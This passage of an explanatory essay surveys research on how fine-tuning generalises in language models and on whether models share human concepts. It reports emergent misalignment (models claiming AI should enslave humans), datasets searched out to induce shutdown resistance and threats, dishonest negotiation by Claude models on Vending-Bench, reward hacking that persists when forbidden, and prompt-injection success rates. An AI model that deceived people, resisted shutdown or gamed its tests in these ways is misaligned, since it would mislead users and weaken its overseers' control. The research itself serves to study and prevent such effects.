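Later stages of training generally did not remove these habits. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 after fine-tuning on examples, after training on preferences and after reinforcement learning, and found that the habits became stronger in some cases and weaker in others. In one mathematics dataset, for example, problems written in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, often came with answers that used a software library Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to new problems increased the model's use of this library by half, and the model made up the results. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematical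 answers did not remove this habit. Larger versions of Tülu 3 also had habits from the same data.

The removal experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and all the tests used single questions, not longer conversations. Still, they suggest that a developer who knows the accidental cue can fix the problem fairly easily by adding examples where the cue is present and the behaviour would be wrong.

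### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model's predictions can also be almost perfect without showing which idea produced them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the bodies,

F = G × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

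where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits would come to rely on something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. When it predicted the next position in a new system, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that just repeated the last position.

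The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning it on thousands of other systems, they used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The program found Newton's formula every time when it searched the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

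In the same study, models trained on transcripts of the board game Othello nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to reproduce the whole board, the models often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The models had apparently learned about as much of the board as their training required, which was enough to tell which moves were legal.

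The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to Vafa and colleagues calling their network a "foundation model", a term for large models with many uses. A network trained only on orbits may indeed reveal little about one trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. But this test covered only five solar systems and did not involve fine-tuning.

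The orbits may also have contained too little information about forces. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a model can't infer that mass from the path. To allow for this in the search for formulas, the researchers gave the model two true forces from each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

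Liu raises a more basic objection in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and many different accounts of the world may work equally well for a model with only one task. On this view, the orbit model didn't need Newton's laws because Kepler's ellipses were enough.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested this with their own models. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Even after training, their published model's representations of the symbols matched the real positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the models less sensitive to their own small errors. They then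 varied how many past positions a model could use.

When the model was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately, and when it was given two, the reverse was true. Newton's law can predict the next position from just the current and previous ones, if they are close together in time, whereas a longer stretch of orbit makes it easier to fit an ellipse. The orbits were of the same kind in both cases, so the model's design determined which idea it learned. The models given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked one that had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's law.

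These experiments don't establish that Vafa and colleagues' model had learned about ellipses. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation in which every sun pulled equally strongly, so their models never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They also measured what the models' activity encoded, not whether the models would use it in a new task. A later section explains why the two can differ. Both groups agree that accurate prediction is not enough to show that a model has found the underlying law. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic systems, where fitting an ellipse fails but Newton's law still holds.

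## Why does training on one task change behaviour on others?

The agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal, but this affected only its behaviour in the game. Fine-tuning a language model can have the side effect of changing its behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the training data. The two best-known examples date from 2025.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers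 less often on a wider set of questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers also trained two control models. One learned from secure code and stayed aligned, so training on code alone did not cause the misalignment. The other learned from insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model showed almost no misalignment outside programming, although it had learned to write much the same code.

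Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported the other example in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

### Guessing who wrote the data

The leading explanation is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic published in 2026. As *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a model learns about many personas, or characters, in pre-training, and post-training then changes how likely its assistant is to be each one. On this account, a model trained on outdated bird names is likely to settle on a character who would use them, and such a character would also know nothing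 about aeroplanes.

Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(author | data) ∝ P(author) × P(data | author)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being helpful and a 1% probability to it being malicious. A helpful assistant leaves an unmentioned security flaw in 1% of its programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one flawed program, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the user had asked for the flaw in order to teach a class, both assistants would have supplied it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

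Taken literally, this arithmetic implies that the model would be malicious every time after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the selected questions. A careless programmer could also have written the flawed code. Moreover, fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps without calculating any of these probabilities. The rule can at best indicate the direction of the model's change.

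Political opinions offer another test, because many people's views on one issue go with predictable views on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose, and another on left-leaning answers. Each model then shifted in the political direction of its training on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Neither changed much on neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

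Graham and colleagues trained a third version on 100 conversations about music, with answers in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country songs. When they asked it open questions about its opinion of various groups of people, 51% of its answers were extreme, compared with 28% for the right-leaning economics model and zero for the original GPT-4.1. They also trained a model on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, whose politics are harder to guess. This model's political shifts were less consistent, and it moved to the left on the environment.

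The persona account implies that the model already associates these opinions before fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues checked this by putting five of the training examples in the prompt of the unmodified GPT-4.1. Its answers shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but much less.

### Giving the model a reason for odd data

The control with the security class suggests that supplying a reason for the odd data could be a remedy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding to the training examples a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. They leave the requests and answers unchanged, and remove the prompt after training.

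In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did both in response to unrelated requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model mostly stopped using capitals but still often used Spanish.

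Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent three sets of training data from causing emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, and the second contained solutions that exploited flaws in their grading. The third contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet it also made GPT-4.1 misaligned on other subjects. In all three cases, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code.

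Whether a prompt worked as an inoculation depended on what it said and what the model had already learned. For the insecure code, a prompt saying that the assistant's code often has a subtle error worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the error did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation after that training, but not before it.

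Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the data less surprising. As with the travel firm's old booking records, an example changes a model little if the model was already likely to give that answer. A model told to be evil is already more likely to write insecure code, so training on that code should change its general behaviour less.

This fits the persona account but doesn't favour it over other explanations, since inoculation also works for Spanish, which has nothing to do with character. The recorder solos are also hard for the persona account to explain. Tan and colleagues propose that the model perceives malice even in harmless odd tastes. But if researchers can say this about any data that later make a model misaligned, the account will fit every result and so can't predict which data will cause misalignment.

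Inoculated models can still be misaligned under some prompts. After training on insecure code with the prompt about an evil assistant, the models still gave misaligned answers when given a new system prompt, "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for misalignment. Models trained on insecure code that was presented as having a legitimate purpose showed a similar pattern. In both cases, explaining the insecure code seems to have restricted where the misalignment appears without removing it. Inoculation can also interfere with wanted behaviour, since GPT-4.1 was worse at learning to use capitals when the prompt mentioned Spanish.

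In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why training under a prompt can keep a behaviour from spreading. In their account, a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays without special instructions, which influences every other character it plays. Training that changes the default persona therefore affects the other characters too, while training under a prompt for a very different character mostly affects only that character.

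To test this, they trained 120 versions of two small models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or confirming a user's wrong solution, under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. After training, they compared how often each model showed the behaviour under its training prompt and under other prompts. The further the training prompt had moved the activity from the default, the more the behaviour was limited to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

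Zhao and colleagues also deliberately brought a model's behaviour under a prompt closer to its default behaviour. They first trained the model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would without one, then taught it to confirm wrong solutions under the playful prompt. Without the first step, the model confirmed wrong solutions 26 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than under others. With the first step, the gap was 5.6 points, so the model confirmed them almost as often under other prompts. An inoculation prompt about an evil assistant may work partly because it takes the model far from its default persona.

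### Side effects that a persona does not explain

If side effects depended only on the character that training selects, it should not matter much how a developer instils a trait. Hunter and colleagues tested this with 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, risk-taking and willingness to help with harmful requests. They instilled each trait in up to four ways and measured the effect on the other 23. The four methods were prompting with an instruction, prompting with eight examples, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait.

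On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target trait. Fine-tuning had similar side effects in different models, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means that two patterns rank the changes in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same models was only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right about the general direction but far from complete, because it does not explain why the training method matters.

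A defender could reply that the two methods use different text. In fine-tuning, the models imitated answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas in reinforcement learning they tried out their own answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on text from three other models. Whatever trait the text was meant to teach, the Llama model picked up some of the general character of two of them, but its resemblance to the third was no better than chance. The model may thus learn about the actual author of the data as well as the character the developer intended.

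Some side effects have little to do with the data's subject. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that expressed no particular trait, and the models still changed. Qwen3.5-9B became slightly more likely to claim that it was sentient and to comply with harmful requests, and less caring towards the user. The average change across fine-tuning for many different traits was in the same direction but larger. This drift closely resembled the difference between the model and its base version, so fine-tuning on almost anything apparently undid some of its post-training.

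Another rival account dispenses with a recognisable author. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait generates data that never mention the trait, and a second model acquires it by training on them. The data can be nothing but lists of numbers. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes a related method that selects examples from an ordinary dataset. For each request *x* and response *y*, it calculates

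score = log P(*y* | instruction, *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*)

where the instruction tells the teacher to have the trait. The method keeps the responses with the highest scores. If a love of owls makes a response only 5% more likely, that response alone reveals almost nothing about owls. But 150 such responses together are about 1,500 times as likely from a teacher that loves owls (1.05 to the power of 150). Training can add up these small differences even though a person reading the data would never notice them. Mathematically, this is close to inferring an author, so the two accounts may differ mainly in whether the author is anyone a person would recognise.

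The simplest account is that behaviour carries over from one subject to another as skills do. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in another, such as home repairs. They found a relationship that earlier researchers had found for the accuracy of classifiers:

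Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance from 50%, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If α is −1 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate rises to 42%.

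For a given pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. Training for less time or with other common settings moved a model along the line, so it gave less unsafe advice in new fields only because it had learned less of it. Training only the last three layers did lower β for unsafe advice, but not for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, which spread to new fields almost completely.

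### Can developers foresee side effects?

A developer can use Mukherjee and colleagues' line only after training a few models and measuring the right behaviour. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's rates from the other four models, the line accounted for a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in sycophancy. But a developer who doesn't suspect that training on bird names can change a model's answers about history, such as those about the telegraph, won't test for that change.

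*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes an attempt to create enough cases to study whether anyone can predict a model's behaviour from its training data. The researchers chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and acting as if it were the nineteenth century. They then searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would produce one of these behaviours in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

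One of their methods imitates evolution. It starts with short descriptions of possible datasets, has a language model write the data and fine-tunes Qwen on them. It scores each description by how natural the data look, how hard the side effect is to guess and how often Qwen shows it. It keeps the best descriptions, and a language model edits them to produce the next generation. Because such a search can produce descriptions that score well by exploiting flaws in the judges, the researchers had different models judge the results again, and 6,575 of the 9,119 candidates passed.

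One of these datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. Most of the datasets (72%) had the same side effect on Qwen3-1.7B and all five other models tested. Among the datasets whose side effects the judges found hardest to predict, the figure was 53%.

The researchers then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the data and choose the side effect from the list of eight. They excluded four people who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 were right in 63% of 168 trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

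Even with eight options, a random guess would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets produced several of the behaviours and any of these counted as correct. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts, the human experts were right 21% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 57% and a random guess 12.5%. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which often counted as correct under the broader scoring because about 67% of the datasets produced it. Somebody who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the human experts under that scoring.

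The model still outperforms the experts under the stricter scoring, but neither figure measures how well anyone could predict the effects of ordinary training data. Prediction was harder here because the researchers had deliberately searched for data that would mislead a reader, but also easier because the participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and chose from a short list. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

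Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast how strongly training for each trait would affect every other trait, reasoning from various theories or from none. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the effects of fine-tuning. The models' predictions of their own changes did worse, at about 0.24. Experiments did better than both kinds of forecast. A developer who instructed the same model to show the trait and measured the others would have reached 0.58 without training anything.

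They also tried forecasting from human psychology. Spiteful people are more likely to be narcissistic, and if models have inherited such patterns, training one trait should raise the other. Forecasts from known correlations in people reached 0.32, and some were badly wrong. For example, psychology predicts that more cooperative people will care more about others and be less willing to do harm, but fine-tuning for cooperation made the models less caring towards users and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations.

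In hindsight, a model trained on examples of cooperation could have learned to go along with whatever anyone asks. But Qwen3.5-9B also became more compliant after fine-tuning for other traits, by an average of 0.56, so part of the rise may be unrelated to cooperation. Training a model to claim that it was sentient had a larger effect, raising self-preservation by 1.10. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once and used language models to do the scoring, but both effects appeared in all three models they tested. They recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even for a harmless trait.

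### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* cites Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after the model's release. Anthropic left this training out of the next version, Opus 4.8, but it had also taught the model to withstand adversarial agents.

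Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model is ten times less overconfident than Opus 4.7. In a test of whether models pass on flawed results without comment, Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to do so. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year in which a model runs a vending machine business, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992.

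*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that an older model negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted, and that Opus 4.8 spent over $9,000 on a "membership" in one run. Andon Labs, which runs the test, says in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 had largely given up deceptive negotiation. A later model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer from a competitor.

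In business examples, a tough negotiator is vague about alternatives and sounds more certain than the facts allow. A model trained on them may learn this manner as part of its general character and use it when reporting on its own work. On the persona account, the model would have inferred from the examples that their author bluffs.

Comparing the two models can't confirm this, because Anthropic changed other things between them. Opus 4.8 earned almost twice as much at a lower effort setting, so the missing training does not explain all of its losses. Andon Labs saw similar deception in Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the business data may not have been the only source of the deception in Opus 4.7.

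Removing the data may also have had a downside. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, attributes some of Opus 4.8's weaknesses in adversarial situations to the missing training. When Anthropic tested models operating a computer without extra safeguards, hidden malicious instructions succeeded in 7.14% of single attempts against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.46% against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 resisted such attacks better in web browsers, but the testers had designed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

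### Is narrow fine-tuning a fair model of real training?

Most of the evidence for side effects comes from experiments that train a model on only one kind of example. Minder and colleagues (2026, discussed by Graham and colleagues) consider this an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in ordinary data. Full post-training covers many tasks, so if a few thousand insecure programs are evidence of a malicious author, a much larger number of honest answers from the same assistant should be evidence against one.

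Graham and colleagues followed the recommendation and added generic data to their political examples, but the shifts persisted. They also found political shifts after training on datasets that a company might plausibly use, such as 50 answers about workplace policy and 62 about business and finance. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual tone of an AI assistant made the shifts smaller. All of these datasets were tiny compared with those used in commercial post-training, and so were the 6,575 datasets in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. That paper warns that a theory that explains its results may not apply to real cases.

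Commercial training has produced other examples besides Opus 4.7. Zhao and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI reported in 2026. A chatbot had been rewarded for metaphors about creatures while playing a "nerdy" character, and it began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place. They also cite research from 2025 in which a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in its tests, and kept doing so even when prompts forbade it. The accidental habits that Murray and colleagues traced in Tülu 3 also came from a full mixture of post-training data.

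The objection casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on their existence. A rate of 20% after training only on insecure code can't be used to predict the effect of the same programs as a small part of a large training mixture. A small effect can still matter in a model with millions of users, but it is harder to find, and a developer who finds one must search far more data for the cause.

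## Do models and people use the same concepts?

A concept is a way of grouping cases that guides judgement and action. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, it cited the telegraph as a recent invention. The model had apparently grouped the names with the beliefs of a nineteenth-century writer. A museum that trained a model this way to write labels with old bird names would have been thinking only of birds, so it and the model would have had different concepts of what the examples had in common.

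Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to agree on concepts before they can agree on values. One of their examples comes from child psychology. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass contains more. A child and an adult may therefore both want to share juice fairly but disagree about what is fair. Teaching the child to care more about fairness would not resolve the disagreement, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

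### Inferring what someone wants

The same trouble arises when an AI system tries to learn people's values by watching them. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse it for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer sees someone's behaviour and infers the reward that person is pursuing. The standard method uses Bayes' rule:

P(*R* | route) ∝ P(route | *R*) × P(*R*)

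Here *R* is a possible set of preferences, and P(route | *R*) is the probability that someone with those preferences would take the observed route. The observer calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the person's steps, assuming that she plans almost perfectly and knows her surroundings as well as the observer does.

People usually plan with a simplified picture, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. Somebody standing in a cycle lane has probably not noticed the lane. An observer who assumes that she has noticed it might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. A better observer infers the preferences and the construal, *C*, together:

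P(*R*, *C* | route) ∝ P(route | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery may be in a courtyard that she can enter only through an unlocked building, but she assumes every building is locked. The experiment represented this with three mazes made of blocks, some with gaps that a walker could pass through. A simulated Alice who ignored the gaps reached her preferred goal in one maze and settled for the less preferred goal in the other two.

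Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the time Alice picks her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach, and that the observer starts with no view about which place she prefers. The observer assumes she knows about the gaps, and sees her choose the bakery once and the restaurant twice. If the bakery is her favourite, the probability of these choices is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002. If the restaurant is her favourite, it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The observer therefore becomes 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant. Now suppose the observer instead starts with a 50% chance that she hasn't noticed the gaps. If she hasn't, she thought she had no choice in two of the mazes, and she chose the bakery in the only maze where she thought she had one. The observer then becomes 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

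The simulations gave the same result. The standard observer was confidently wrong about the Alice who ignored the gaps, while the observer who considered construals was right. Both did equally well when Alice understood the gaps. An assistant that learns from past bookings could make the standard observer's mistake if an employee took the five o'clock flight because she never scrolled down to the nine o'clock one.

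Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse an observer can do at the true task by ignoring the construal:

loss ≤ *D* × *R*max × γ / (1 − γ)²

*D* measures the largest difference between the person's picture of the world and the real one, *R*max is the largest possible reward, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. Increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the last factor from 90 to 9,900. A system that plans further ahead could therefore lose far more from the same misunderstanding, though the formula doesn't show how much it would usually lose.

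The researchers then showed 100 people replays of the routes and asked them whether the walker had noticed the gaps and which goal she preferred. At least 98% identified the preferred goal in the three easier scenarios, and 70% did so in the hard one. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with those of the observer who considered construals and at 0.757 with those of the standard observer. Each correlation covers only four scenarios, so the 70% is better evidence, because it shows that most people correctly identified the goal in the scenario that the standard observer got wrong.

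### Are some concepts natural?

An observer can't infer Alice's construal unless it considers the possibility that she ignores gaps. With people's concepts in general, there might be far too many possibilities to consider. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a reason to think there are fewer. A kettle of water contains more molecules than anyone could track, but a person across the room needs to know only a few things about it, such as how much water it holds and how hot the water is. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that most systems have short summaries like this, which contain nearly everything that matters at a distance. He thinks that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones because they are useful for so many purposes.

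If Wentworth is right, an AI that learns about the physical world will have a concept of trees much like ours. He adds in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that natural concepts are roughly discrete. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and people elsewhere may distinguish several kinds. But he thinks no two people's concepts of snow differ only slightly, which would explain how somebody can learn the word from a few examples. A developer's examples would then only need to be close enough to pick out one concept.

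Other commenters on the post doubt that this holds for all concepts. One finds it more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. Another describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress between two islands by the position of a third relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists assumed that the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators and the anthropologists all had human brains and sailed on the same sort of sea, but they had learned to navigate with different tools.

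The second commenter also gives an example of values changing a concept. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, people valued fast travel, so the law changed its concept of ownership and landowners could no longer forbid flights. Concepts therefore depend on values, as well as values on concepts as Rane and colleagues describe, and developers may have to work on both together.

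*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that some concepts must translate between two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions but explain them by different hidden variables. Roughly, such a concept must account for everything that separate parts of a system have in common, and each part alone must reveal it. The temperature of a room comes close, because it explains why thermometers at opposite ends agree, and either thermometer is enough to measure it. The proof still holds if these conditions are nearly met, but it assumes that the two reasoners make the same predictions, which a person and a language model often don't. "Suitable trip" may not meet the conditions either, since neither the fare nor the departure time alone reveals whether a trip is suitable.

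### Do models come to agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations, and a larger model is more likely to find the best one. The researchers also expect networks to favour simple solutions, which would push different models towards the same one.

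They show what the models might converge on with an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. Certain learning methods represent two things, *a* and *b*, as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

If sand and sea each appear in 10% of scenes, chance alone would put them together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 5%, the ratio is 5. A model of the pictures and a model of the captions would find the same ratios and therefore the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some evidence for this in colours. They arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs, and colour words by how often they occur together in text. Both arrangements were close to the one people perceive.

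Real captions leave out much of the picture, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". To test real models, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. Each pair's score is the share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions, so two matches give a score of 0.2. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the average score over all the pairs reached only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

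Later tests have mostly narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can appear more similar by chance. Wider models have more numbers in each vector, which raises some similarity scores, and deeper ones have more layers among which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and found the score that only 5% of the shuffled sets exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

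corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction turns a score of 0.3 into 0.125 when the threshold is 0.2. After the correction, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure that compares all the items at once, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are.

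*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement on neighbours. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Given a photograph of a car and millions of alternatives, a vision model might choose a car in the same pose, while a language model might choose a caption about the same make. When the researchers expanded the set to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The gains from better language models also levelled off in recent models.

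Ten neighbours are about 1% of the small set but less than a millionth of the large one, so the larger test measures much finer agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% in both sets, agreement stayed stable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore attributes at least part of the collapse to scale. But models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept agreeing in the large sets, so the finer test does show a difference between learning from pictures and learning from text. Vision and text models share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds that models agree on relations across the whole set, but that this agreement weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely.

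All these tests compare models with other models, so agreement doesn't establish that people share the models' concepts, or that the structure of the world leads learners to them. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models copy the compressed picture of the world that people have already put into their writing. Two models could therefore agree because both learned from people. That would weaken the evidence for natural abstractions, but it may help the travel firm, whose assistant learned about airports from travellers.

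### How people and models sort ordinary things

Researchers can compare people and models by asking both to make the same judgements. If asked for the odd one out among a bicycle, a unicycle and a giraffe, nearly everyone will choose the giraffe. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such choices from models, covering 1,854 objects. They looked for a small set of dimensions that could account for the choices, and found 66. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions that other researchers had derived from human choices. People seemed to rely more on how things look, and the models more on what kind of thing they are.

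Du and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, and "odd one out" questions about everyday objects mostly test broad categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues examined differences between members of the same category, using typicality ratings from psychology experiments of the 1970s. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The models' representations grouped words into categories much as people do, but matched people's typicality ratings only weakly.

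Shani and colleagues relate this to a trade-off between compression and nuance. In simplified form, they score a way of grouping things by

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the amount of information the groups preserve about individual items, and distortion is how much the items within each group differ. Putting every animal in one group makes complexity low and distortion high, while giving each animal its own group does the reverse. The study combines the two into a single score, using a number β to set how much distortion matters. The models' groups generally scored lower than people's, which makes them more efficient by this measure. The researchers suggest that people keep apparently wasteful detail because they use concepts for many purposes. Choosing a bird as a pet, for example, requires different information from choosing one to eat or photograph. The study compared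 isolated words, though, and a model's representation of "penguin" also depends on the sentence around it.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Wentworth that how well an AI's concepts match people's should depend on what the concepts are about. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects more disagreement about concepts of possible actions, and the most about concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up. For example, whether a textbook is "easy to understand" depends partly on the reader's mind. An AI that finds nothing effortful might lack that concept and instead classify problems by which of several methods solve them.

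Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, both depend on the thinker in this way. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but he is less sure that human values themselves are. People also disagree over concepts of this sort. For example, after an annulment, a priest may say that a couple were never married, while their neighbours say they were.

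One answer to Yudkowsky is that an AI that predicts people needs their concepts even if it has no use for them itself. Language models learn from millions of complaints about difficult textbooks and exhausting journeys, so they probably represent what people find difficult or exhausting. This answer does not address Yudkowsky's separate worry that training may fail to make an AI act on a concept it has.

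### Defining a concept and applying it

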